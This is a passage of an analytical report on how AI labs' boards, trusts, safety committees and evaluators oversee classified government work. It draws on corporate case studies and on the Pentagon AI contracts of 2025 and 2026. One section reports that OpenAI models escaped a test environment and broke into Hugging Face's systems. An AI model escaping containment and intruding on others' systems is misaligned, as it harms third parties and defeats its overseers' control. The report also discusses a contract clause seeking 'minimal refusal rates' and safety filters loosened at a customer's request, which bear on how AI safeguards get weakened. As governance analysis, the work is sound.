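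No public account establishes whether Yahoo's directors knew of the directive, approved the response or reviewed it later, though a board might expect to hear about a decision with such large consequences for customers. According to an account that Rep. Ted Lieu's office published, Yahoo also seems to have left the program out of its transparency report on government requests, so directors would not have learned about it there.

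The board did investigate a separate security failure, the theft of data from 500 million Yahoo accounts in 2014. An independent committee of directors found that the legal team had enough information to investigate the theft further but hadn't done so. In March 2017 Yahoo disclosed that Mayer would get no bonus for 2016 and that Bell had resigned. The theft wasn't classified, so the directors could investigate it and publish their findings. They also had a strong financial reason to act, because Yahoo was trying to sell its main business to Verizon.

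Yahoo's security team discovered the program because it ran on computers the team was responsible for protecting. An AI lab's safety team could similarly discover a program running on the lab's own servers, but not one running on a classified government network.

### Qwest, 2001 to 2009

Joseph Nacchio, chief executive of the Denver telephone company Qwest, sold about 1.25 million Qwest shares in April and May 2001. That September he cut the company's revenue forecast by $1 billion. Prosecutors accused him of insider trading, because he had known that Qwest was relying on one-time sales of fiber-optic capacity to meet its targets and that those sales were drying up. Nacchio replied that he had also had secret information that led him to expect Qwest to win large classified contracts.

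Deseret News reported that Nacchio said he was the only person at Qwest who knew of these prospects. He had learned about the government's needs partly through his seat on a federal telecommunications panel. But others knew something about the company's secret business. James Payne, who ran Qwest's government division, later described a meeting between Nacchio and the NSA. Robin Szeliga, a finance executive who became chief financial officer in 2001, knew of some classified contracts Qwest had already booked, according to a live blog of the trial by the Denver magazine 5280.

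Szeliga couldn't assess the contracts that Nacchio still hoped to win. She testified that he said he couldn't explain because the information was classified, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Nextgov's *Qwest's Optical Illusion* (2007). Burnett and Smith reported in *Documents* (2007) that she also had to stay out of a meeting with a government official at the ranch of Qwest's founder, Philip Anschutz, presumably because she had no clearance.

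It isn't clear what the rest of the board knew. Anschutz testified that Nacchio was responsible for keeping the directors informed, and that he drew up the budget and set the public forecasts. If Nacchio really was the only person who knew about the expected contracts, the directors had to take his optimism on trust.

Secrecy may have weakened another check at Qwest. Drake Tempest, the general counsel, had to approve executives' plans for selling stock, and could do so only if the executive had no important unpublished information. If the secret contracts were as valuable as Nacchio later claimed, Tempest needed to know about them, but Nacchio may not have been free to tell him.

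Outsiders could roughly judge from Qwest's finances how much the secret work mattered. CFO (2006) reported that prosecutors put all of Qwest's government contracts at 1.5% of revenue, and the classified ones at less. A finance executive testified that Qwest's global unit hoped for $119 million in government contracts, including classified ones, in the second half of 2001. That was about 3% of the unit's $4 billion forecast, according to Fox News. The estimate may have omitted contracts that only Nacchio knew about. Even so, directors without clearances could have asked how much of the forecast depended on secret work, and doubted any answer that the finance staff couldn't support.

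#### What the filings revealed

The details emerged because prosecutors charged Nacchio with a financial crime. His lawyers filed documents under seal, and the court released censored versions at The Denver Post's request in October 2007, six months after the verdict. *Nacchio affects spy probe* (Vuong, 2007) described their contents.

Nacchio also alleged in the filings that NSA officials asked Qwest, at a meeting on February 27, 2001, to join a surveillance program that the company considered illegal. By Payne's account, Nacchio answered that Qwest couldn't do something its general counsel had told it not to do, but that he might agree if they found a legal way. Nakashima and Eggen report in *Wiretap request sought pre-9/11* that Nacchio claimed the government then withdrew a $200 million contract in revenge.

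The claim of revenge is doubtful. Prosecutors produced a document showing that Qwest was a supplier to the group that won the NSA contract that July. But Emptywheel's blog post *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007) pointed out that the filing didn't dispute that the agency had made the request. If Payne's account is accurate, a lawyer who knew about a secret request kept the company from agreeing to it. Yahoo's general counsel also knew about a secret demand, but Yahoo complied. Access lets an officer object, but it changes the outcome only if the officer does so and the chief executive listens.

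#### What the courts admitted and decided

Before the trial, both sides agreed that the jury could see financial data from the contracts as long as the agencies' names stayed secret, Fierce Network reported. Judge Edward Nottingham then refused to let Nacchio argue that the government had retaliated. He also ruled that Nacchio could raise the classified defense only if he testified himself. Nacchio called no witnesses to support that defense. In April 2007 the jury convicted him on 19 of 42 counts, and the judge later sentenced him to six years in prison.

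In *United States v. Nacchio* (2008), a divided three-judge Tenth Circuit panel ordered a new trial because Judge Nottingham had wrongly excluded an economist's testimony, but it upheld his exclusion of the classified evidence. The panel held that an insider with important information must either disclose it or not trade, even if secrecy makes disclosure impossible. It wrote that someone who trades on the combined effect of good and bad secrets "has violated the law in two respects, not none". The full appeals court reinstated the conviction in February 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, according to JURIST (2009).

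The appeals court never had to decide whether the secret contracts were real or valuable, because they wouldn't have helped Nacchio even if they were. Similarly, if a chief executive says that a classified model is safe for reasons the directors can't hear, the board could decline to count that as evidence.

Secrecy also affected a civil case against Nacchio and four other Qwest executives and employees. The defendants wanted details of sales to intelligence agencies to show that income from fiber-optic capacity was more dependable than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) claimed. The SEC invoked the state secrets privilege, then rewrote its complaint to cover only particular sales that it believed involved no secrets. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Nacchio et al* (2009), Judge Marcia Krieger of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado let the case continue.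 She reasoned that the defendants could defend those sales on their merits without evidence about the classified ones.

### Google, 2018

Early in 2018, engineers in Google's cloud division, known to colleagues as the Group of Nine, refused to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from the rest of a network. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. The engineers objected to helping the government wage war, according to four current and former employees quoted anonymously in Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018).

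The engineers knew about the feature because their job included building it. Most staff outside the cloud division didn't hear of Project Maven, Google's existing Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, until February 2018, five months after the company signed it. Diane Greene, who ran the division, told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but later reports put it at $15 million and possibly as much as $250 million. She eventually admitted that she hadn't always had accurate information. Bloomberg's account doesn't suggest that secrecy rules caused her mistake. Boards, too, may lack information because of ordinary failures of communication, not only because of classification.

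News of Maven spread on Google's internal message boards. That June, Bloomberg reported the engineers' refusal, citing sources. One said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had agreed to postpone the air gap. Another said only that the group had managed to reduce its scope. More than 4,000 people, about 5% of full-time staff, signed a petition against Maven. Google let the contract expire and adopted principles that ruled out weapons work but allowed other sales to the military.

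The engineers had influence but no formal authority. They could refuse to do the work, but the feature wasn't very difficult to build, and Google could have given the job to someone else. By 2024 Google was selling an air-gapped version of its cloud that the government had approved for Top Secret work.

Google's managers also adapted to staff protests. In 2021, when Google was seeking another large Pentagon cloud contract, Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said the company's leaders had been "caught flat-footed" by the earlier protests and suggested they were better prepared this time (Fortune, 2021). According to a former employee who resigned over Maven, Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Staff protested again in 2026, when Google agreed to supply its models for classified networks, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee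 revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that they had less leverage than before.

In 2018, engineers without clearances could discuss the air gap openly and refuse to build it because it was an unclassified product feature. Once a company has an isolated system and cleared staff to run it, it may not need anyone else's help with a new secret project. A safety committee that wants conditions on classified work would therefore have the most influence before the company builds the facilities for it.

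### Microsoft, 2025

In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They also reported that some Microsoft engineers had worked closely with the unit on the system's security. Microsoft's leaders said they had not known what kind of data the unit was storing.

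An earlier review hadn't found the problem. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its cloud and AI products had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The investigators examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not read the Israeli military's files because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company's records supported parts of the report, including details of the military's storage use in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft then cut off some cloud and AI services to the military unit.

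A company can enforce some limits on a customer without seeing the customer's secrets. Microsoft banned mass surveillance of civilians in its terms and found enough evidence to act in its own records. An AI lab would have similar records, such as invoices, requests for technical help and figures for the computing power a customer buys. An excluded director could ask for a review of any that were unclassified.

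However, the investigators were checking a detailed allegation from outside the company. Smith credited The Guardian with information that Microsoft couldn't have obtained itself because of its privacy promises. The May review, which had no such lead, had missed the problem. Business records seem better for confirming a suspicion than for raising one, and an unacknowledged program is designed to prevent the leaks that would raise suspicion.

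Microsoft also ran the servers and could measure how much the customer used them. A lab that hands a model to a contractor for use on a classified network may know little more than what the contractor paid. If the connection to a particular agency were secret, even the invoice might be classified. Because Microsoft's customer was a foreign military, US clearance rules weren't what kept the company from looking at the data.

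### Why the known cases may mislead

All four cases became public through leaks or a trial. Former Yahoo employees talked to Reuters, Google's engineers had sympathetic colleagues, and journalists found sources who knew what Unit 8200 was doing. Nacchio's lawyers described Qwest's secret meetings because he faced prison.

Successful oversight rarely produces events like these. If a cleared director quietly persuades a chief executive to turn down a dangerous project, nobody has much reason to leak it, and the director may break the law by mentioning it. Even Qwest's reported refusal to join the NSA program became public only through a newspaper report in 2006 and the court filings. Other companies may have refused similar requests without outsiders hearing of it.

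Some failures also stay hidden. If Yahoo's security team had missed the email program, Stamos would have had no reason to resign over it, and perhaps nobody would have told a reporter. A failure is least likely to surface when very few people know about it and all of them approve of the work. Some compartmented programs fit this description, so the cases that would matter most for AI labs may be the hardest to find.

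What the public learns also depends on who talks. Reuters' sources included former employees, and some Yahoo staff had been angry about the decision to comply. Nacchio was trying to overturn a conviction. Their accounts may be accurate, but officials often couldn't respond in detail without revealing secrets.

Four cases can't establish how often companies exclude the people responsible for safety, or how often the exclusion does harm. The cases could make oversight look better or worse than it is, because other successes and failures are missing. A better estimate would require someone with access to examine a sample of companies chosen regardless of whether anything had gone wrong. The 1996 audit of foreign-owned contractors came closer to this than any of the four cases, although its sample wasn't random. No comparable audit of AI labs appears to be public.

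## What the AI labs' governance documents provide

Nobody has published an audit of how AI labs oversee classified work, so outsiders have to rely mainly on documents the labs have published or agreed with regulators. These documents set out formal powers, but outsiders can't use them to rule out private arrangements. For example, a director may hold an unannounced clearance, or an unpublished contract may give a committee access beyond its public terms.

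OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed the most. Both created unusual bodies to supervise the company and then had to explain them, OpenAI to two state attorneys general and Anthropic to stock market investors.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds the models. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also lets it remove them. The foundation keeps these powers as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only its board can decide to give up.

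The company also needs the foundation's written approval for six kinds of action, including changing its mission, selling major assets and creating new shares that can vote on directors. Signing a government contract is not one of the six. The list resembles the decisions that US security rules let a foreign parent company keep for itself.

On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They can't weigh shareholders' profits against it. This should make it easier for them to refuse a lucrative classified contract they consider unsafe, provided they know enough about the work to judge its safety.

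The California agreement doesn't mention classified work, clearances or government customers. Neither does the Delaware Department of Justice's summary of the Delaware terms, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On paper, then, the foundation has the same powers over a model for the Pentagon as over ChatGPT, although federal secrecy law still limits what its directors may learn.

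The California terms require the foundation to tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the authority of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. This could apply if OpenAI took classified work away from the committee, as a company might do to satisfy the wording of an exclusion resolution. State officials could then ask about the change at their quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff, without seeing anything secret. But OpenAI might not have to tell them anything if it decided that the committee's authority had never covered classified work.

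### The power to halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation rather than the company. It oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, and a contract is supposed to give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. It can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

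The committee has used this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the committee had formally requested two delays and had held up other models by asking for more data, and that the company hadn't resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers who criticized the restructuring, calls this encouraging but points out that OpenAI hasn't explained when or why the committee acted.

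It is less clear how far the power extends to classified work. If the government wants a model that the public already uses, the committee has presumably had its chance to object to its release, and putting a copy on a classified network may not count as another release. Training a version on classified data looks more like model development, which the committee oversees. But its members couldn't judge that version properly without test results, which might be classified.

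OpenAI could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing the contract containing the approval right, or the September 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority. It had published neither when Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026. The lawyers also asked OpenAI to say whether the committee had reviewed the company's Pentagon contract.

Kolter doesn't sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings. He receives all the information the board regularly gets, plus anything else it gets about AI safety. This is a strong right to information, but it depends on what the company tells its board. If executives briefed only a chair with a security clearance about a classified model, OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to inform Kolter because the board itself hadn't been informed.

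The committee may also miss problems that aren't secret. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May but hadn't understood what it meant. The company then took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack.

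It isn't public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the foundation and the company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". Such a committee would be even less likely to notice a failure on a classified network.

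### Who at OpenAI might have access

Paul Nakasone is the OpenAI director whom outsiders would most expect to see classified work. A retired Army general, he led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command until early 2024. He joined the board that June, and OpenAI also put him on its Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain lists him as a director of both the foundation and the company.

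His career doesn't establish that he holds a clearance today, let alone that he has access to a particular OpenAI project. The security rules may be a better guide to who is cleared. If the company holds a facility clearance, its chair, Taylor, and its chief executive, Altman, would normally need clearances. Both also sit on the foundation's board, so the foundation could have two directors who knew about a classified project and couldn't discuss it with the other nine.

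Critics dislike how much the two boards overlap. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company's compliance with the California agreement, reports that only two of the foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. People who run a company are poorly placed to check it on behalf of a charity. But the overlap has an accidental benefit for classified work, because directors cleared through the company bring what they know about that work to the foundation's board.

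The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. They may understand the models' risks better than most of their colleagues, but the rules give them a weaker basis for getting a clearance than the company's chair has. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He has worked for a government office that evaluates AI, but that doesn't show he is cleared for OpenAI's projects.

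In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify very little about a classified deployment, so they cannot use that standard to credit or blame OpenAI for its military work.

In November 2026 OpenAI also hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as a senior counselor on national security. He may know more than most of the directors about how the military would use AI. But OpenAI described his job as advising on national security work and helping staff understand what security agencies need, rather than supervising the work.

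### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its trust power over board membership but no veto over models. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the trust authority to elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board. Anthropic filed this version of its prospectus on November 17, three days before it completed its stock market listing. The October original, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), has the same terms. The cover of each filing summarizes the structure without mentioning classified work, clearances or exceptions for government customers.

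The trust's power has grown as planned. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and three eventually.

Anthropic calls the trust a check on how the company "develops and deploys AI", but the check is indirect. According to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Trustees who objected to a classified deployment would have to persuade the board to end it, or replace directors until the board agreed.

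The trustees would first have to learn about the deployment. Under the 2023 terms, the trust receives advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. A huge Pentagon contract might require such notice, but a few researchers' work for a secret program probably wouldn't. If management could approve the work without the board, there would be no board action requiring notice.

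The trustees also reportedly receive regular safety briefings and can ask for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. At a briefing, they could ask whether the company's tests cover every model version a customer uses. Executives could usually answer without revealing secrets, though even a yes or no might be sensitive if the program were unacknowledged.

The trust has five seats, one of them empty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees:

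- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist and a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security.

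Two of the four have a background in security. Anthropic said that Fontaine brought "deep foreign policy and national security experience" to the trust. Stubbs may have handled classified material more recently, because JASON does some classified studies. Neither man's biography proves that he holds a clearance now.

If Anthropic holds a facility clearance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its board chair, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is also the company's president, would normally need clearances. Both are founders and executives, so no director independent of management would have access unless officials also cleared one. This matters more at Anthropic than at a company with an outside chair, because the trust can act only through the directors it elects.

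### The founders' share and the power to overrule the trust

The listing also secured the founders' control over most other decisions. Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds one special share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. It decides who fills the board seats that the trust doesn't control. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. According to Lichtenberg, the share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

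The founders alone can't outvote the trust on its own seats. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Anthropic has created a class of shares that gives non-founder employees a vote on limited matters.

Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on an online forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Involving employees may protect the trust somewhat, since many join Anthropic because they care about safety and might refuse to help the founders weaken it.

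Secrecy would make such a vote difficult. Suppose the trustees replaced several directors because of a classified project, and the founders asked the employees to help overrule them. The trustees couldn't explain in detail what was wrong with the project. The founders might say they had good reasons they couldn't share, and most employees couldn't tell who was right.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The four biographies give this view some support, because none of the trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety.

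The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue over the directors' public benefit duty. A $2 million stake is now enough, which is about 24,100 shares at the $83 offering price that Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the sale closed. Public shareholders otherwise have little influence, and their shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote. Because the founders hold the majority, Nasdaq's rules also let Anthropic operate without a majority of independent directors.

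### Safety officers and whom they report to

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, puts a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of enforcing it. Under the 2025 version, the officer approved certain decisions to train or deploy models and reviewed major contracts for consistency with the policy. The officer also had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophe. If the officer and the chief executive decided to deploy a model after a risk assessment, they had to share the decision with the board and the trust before going ahead.

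These duties would be useful for classified work because the officer could review a contract before anyone received secret information under it, and could take a serious breach to the board. However, the policy was about catastrophic risks, so an officer might find that a contract to help choose military targets did not violate it.

The post also wasn't fully independent, because Jared Kaplan, who took it in 2024, is one of the seven founders who control the special share. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the officer's current duties may differ.

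OpenAI gives similar work to a group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the group determines whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Company leaders make the final decision, and the board can reverse it. As of September 2026, OpenAI hadn't updated the framework since April 2025, so it didn't reflect the Safety and Security Committee's move to the foundation.

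In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework, designed to comply with California and EU laws. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates such a framework. *Not For Private Gain* describes the new document as narrower and weaker than OpenAI's other safety policy, and says it omits, among other things, the advisory group's responsibility for risk decisions. OpenAI's stronger safety policy may therefore be harder to enforce than its weaker one.

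If a safety officer gets access to classified work, that access is personal, so a successor would have to obtain their own. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July 2026, days before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Turnover like this could leave a classified project without a cleared safety expert for months.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Late in 2026, both labs invited outside evaluators to work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

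OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as accepting embedded evaluators even if its rivals don't, although the company wants other measures for pacing AI development to apply to the whole industry.

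Neither company appears to have said publicly whether the evaluators may examine classified deployments. Access similar to an employee's wouldn't be enough, because ordinary employees can't see classified work. Like outside trustees, the evaluators would need someone to sponsor their clearances without compromising their independence.

Evaluators with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information would also have to submit related writing to the government for review before publishing it. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports doesn't bind the government. In banking, by contrast, examiners work for the regulator and have a legal right to inspect the books.

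Evaluators without security clearances could still test the original model thoroughly and ask which versions they hadn't seen. If METR stated in a public report that its staff had examined no government deployments, directors and trustees would at least know that part of the company's work lacked outside review.

### Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and Meta

The other large suppliers don't appear to have an independent body with powers like those of OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust.

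In 2019 Google set up an outside council to advise on AI ethics, then dissolved it about a week later after staff objected to some of the members. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has an ordinary board, and its two founders hold most of the shareholder votes.

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. One of its board committees deals with public policy, including the responsible use of AI, but its members answer to the same shareholders as the rest of the board.

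Mark Zuckerberg holds Meta shares with extra votes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Meta also has an independent Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts bind the company, but the board has no authority over military contracts or the release of AI models. This arrangement shows that a company controlled by its founder can agree to obey outsiders on a narrow subject.

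SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, acquired his AI company xAI in February 2026. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by 2024. SpaceX has launched secret satellites for years, so it must already have managers with security clearances.

### The powers compared

The table gives each body's formal powers over classified work as of December 2026. "Indirectly" means by replacing directors or persuading them to act, and "not public" means no published document appears to settle the question.

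| Body | Know of the work | Approve it beforehand | Stop it | Appoint or remove those in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Not public | No stated right over contracts | Indirectly | Yes, all the company's directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Chair gets what the company's board gets; access to secrets not public | Yes on safety and security, but whether this covers classified work is not public | Can halt releases; effect on classified systems not public | No |
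| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Not public | Assesses risks; company leaders decide | No | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Notice of some board actions under 2023 terms; access to secrets not public | No | Indirectly | Yes, most directors |
| Anthropic's founders, through their special share | Not public, though some are executives | No, except as executives | Indirectly | Yes, the other directors |
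| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Reviewed major contracts under the 2025 policy; access to secrets not public | Approved some deployments under that policy; current terms may differ | Not public | No |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | Not public | No | No | No |
| Independent body at Google, SpaceX, Microsoft or Meta | None known | None known | None known | None known |

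## What the classified AI contracts of 2025 and 2026 give safety teams

The labs' governance documents barely mention government customers, so a safety team's rights over a model on a classified network depend mostly on the contract. Outsiders have seen only fragments of these contracts. OpenAI has published a few clauses from one of its contracts, and the government has released redacted records of several deals. Everything else known publicly about the terms comes from press reports and the companies' own descriptions.

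### The prototype contracts of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Few details emerged until The Intercept, a news site, sued for the paperwork under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes deals that went well beyond selling software. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and to advise the military on AI.

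Under all four contracts, the Pentagon could give the labs test data, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would brief officials on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading. Google would also brief them on adversaries' AI tactics. Some of these briefings would be classified.

A safety team could use test data drawn from military tasks to check a model on the work it will do. It isn't public whether any of this material reached a safety team. Only cleared staff could attend the classified briefings.

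The labs also agreed to run exercises that predict how future models might cause harm, and to work through hypothetical crises with officials. This gives them a formal role in safety, but only as advisers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and she wanted independent assessments instead. Forecasts about future models also can't replace seeing how the military uses the current one.

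### The clause on "minimal refusal rates"

A model's trained refusals still work on a classified network when nobody from the lab is watching. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that one of the released documents, an updated version of OpenAI's contract, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", which would have weakened those refusals.

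OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. It told Biddle that the document was an early draft from the Pentagon, that the company rejected the wording, and that the signed contract omits it. The Pentagon also called it a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labeled a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted some expanded version of the contract with the same number.

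When asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

OpenAI's denial is specific, and the company would look very bad if the signed contract later proved it false. But the redacted records can't settle the question. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, and someone at OpenAI had to notice the clause and object before the company signed. OpenAI hasn't said whether that person worked on safety.

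### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI reached a deal to put its models on classified networks. The next day it published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a post that mixes quotations from the contract with the company's account of what the contract achieves. The quotations are better evidence, but they cover much less than the company's account.

#### What the published clauses allow

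The quoted text lets the military use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction adds little, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control.

Those other rules are weak. In a July letter to the Defense Secretary, Democratic Senator Warren (2026) wrote that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main restriction is a Pentagon directive that requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon could rewrite it.

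OpenAI answers that its contract locks in the laws and policies as they stood at signing. The published text partly supports this, because its requirement to test autonomous systems cites the January 2023 version of the directive. But the phrase about human control has no date, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

OpenAI and the Pentagon tightened the surveillance wording within days, after a public backlash. The text OpenAI published on March 2 bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. That closed a gap, since the government can lawfully buy such data and analyze it with AI, according to legal experts who spoke to Nolan. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day, citing sources, that the two sides had agreed on the language but hadn't formally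 signed it. In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement contains the restrictions.

The amendment covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Analysts who collected Americans' messages while searching foreign ones could say they had not intended to surveil or track Americans. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its AI contracts permit this kind of incidental surveillance.

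#### What OpenAI says it controls

The protections that matter most to a safety team appear only in OpenAI's description. According to OpenAI, the military uses the models through the cloud and can't install them on drones or other devices. OpenAI says it runs the safety stack itself, with "full discretion" over it, and can update the classifiers that flag or block dangerous uses. It says this will let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines.

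Cloud-only deployment helps keep models from running on drones, though a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow for that anyway. It doesn't stop a model from suggesting targets to an officer at a desk. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

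OpenAI's full discretion over its safety stack can also conflict with the Pentagon's permission to use the system for all lawful purposes. If OpenAI's classifiers blocked a lawful request that a commander considered urgent, each side could cite the contract in its favor. The published clauses don't establish which term would prevail.

OpenAI also promises cleared engineers to help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". The company adds that the researchers will "help improve systems over time", which suggests a looser role than in discussions of weapons, where a human in the loop usually approves each action. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many researchers there are, whether they can read the military's prompts, whether they can stop anything or whom they report to.

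The released records confirm that OpenAI engineers and other staff can work in "warfighting support settings", including the headquarters that run military operations, according to The Intercept. The permission is in an amended contract dated February 27, which also has a section called "System Oversight" that the government redacted completely. That section might give OpenAI's researchers access to usage records, or it might just as easily describe how the Pentagon supervises OpenAI.

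OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract", but it published no termination clause. Standard federal contracts usually require a supplier to keep working while the two sides resolve a dispute, so the missing wording could determine whether OpenAI can leave at once or only after months of argument.

### Google and xAI

Google signed its own classified deal in April 2026, one day after more than 580 employees urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. Google hasn't published the contract. The Information, a technology news site, first reported the terms, and other outlets repeated them.

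The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes wording that permits "any lawful government purpose". It also reports that under the deal the military "should not" use the system for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate" human oversight and control. Lawyers don't read this as a prohibition, and the reported terms don't define "appropriate". Google also has no right to veto lawful decisions about military operations.

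The largest reported difference between the Google and OpenAI deals is who controls the safety filters. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI claims full discretion over its own. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a safeguard if it stopped the government from doing something lawful.

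Some of these requests would be sensible. For example, a filter that blocks questions about explosives would hinder a bomb disposal unit. But Google's safety staff might have to loosen a filter without learning why, and they couldn't watch what happened afterward. They would maintain the filters, but the customer would decide whether to keep them.

The table separates the two companies' terms by the kind of evidence behind them.

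| Subject | OpenAI, published contract text | OpenAI, company's description | Google, press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes", with conditions | Three red lines still apply | "Any lawful government purpose" |
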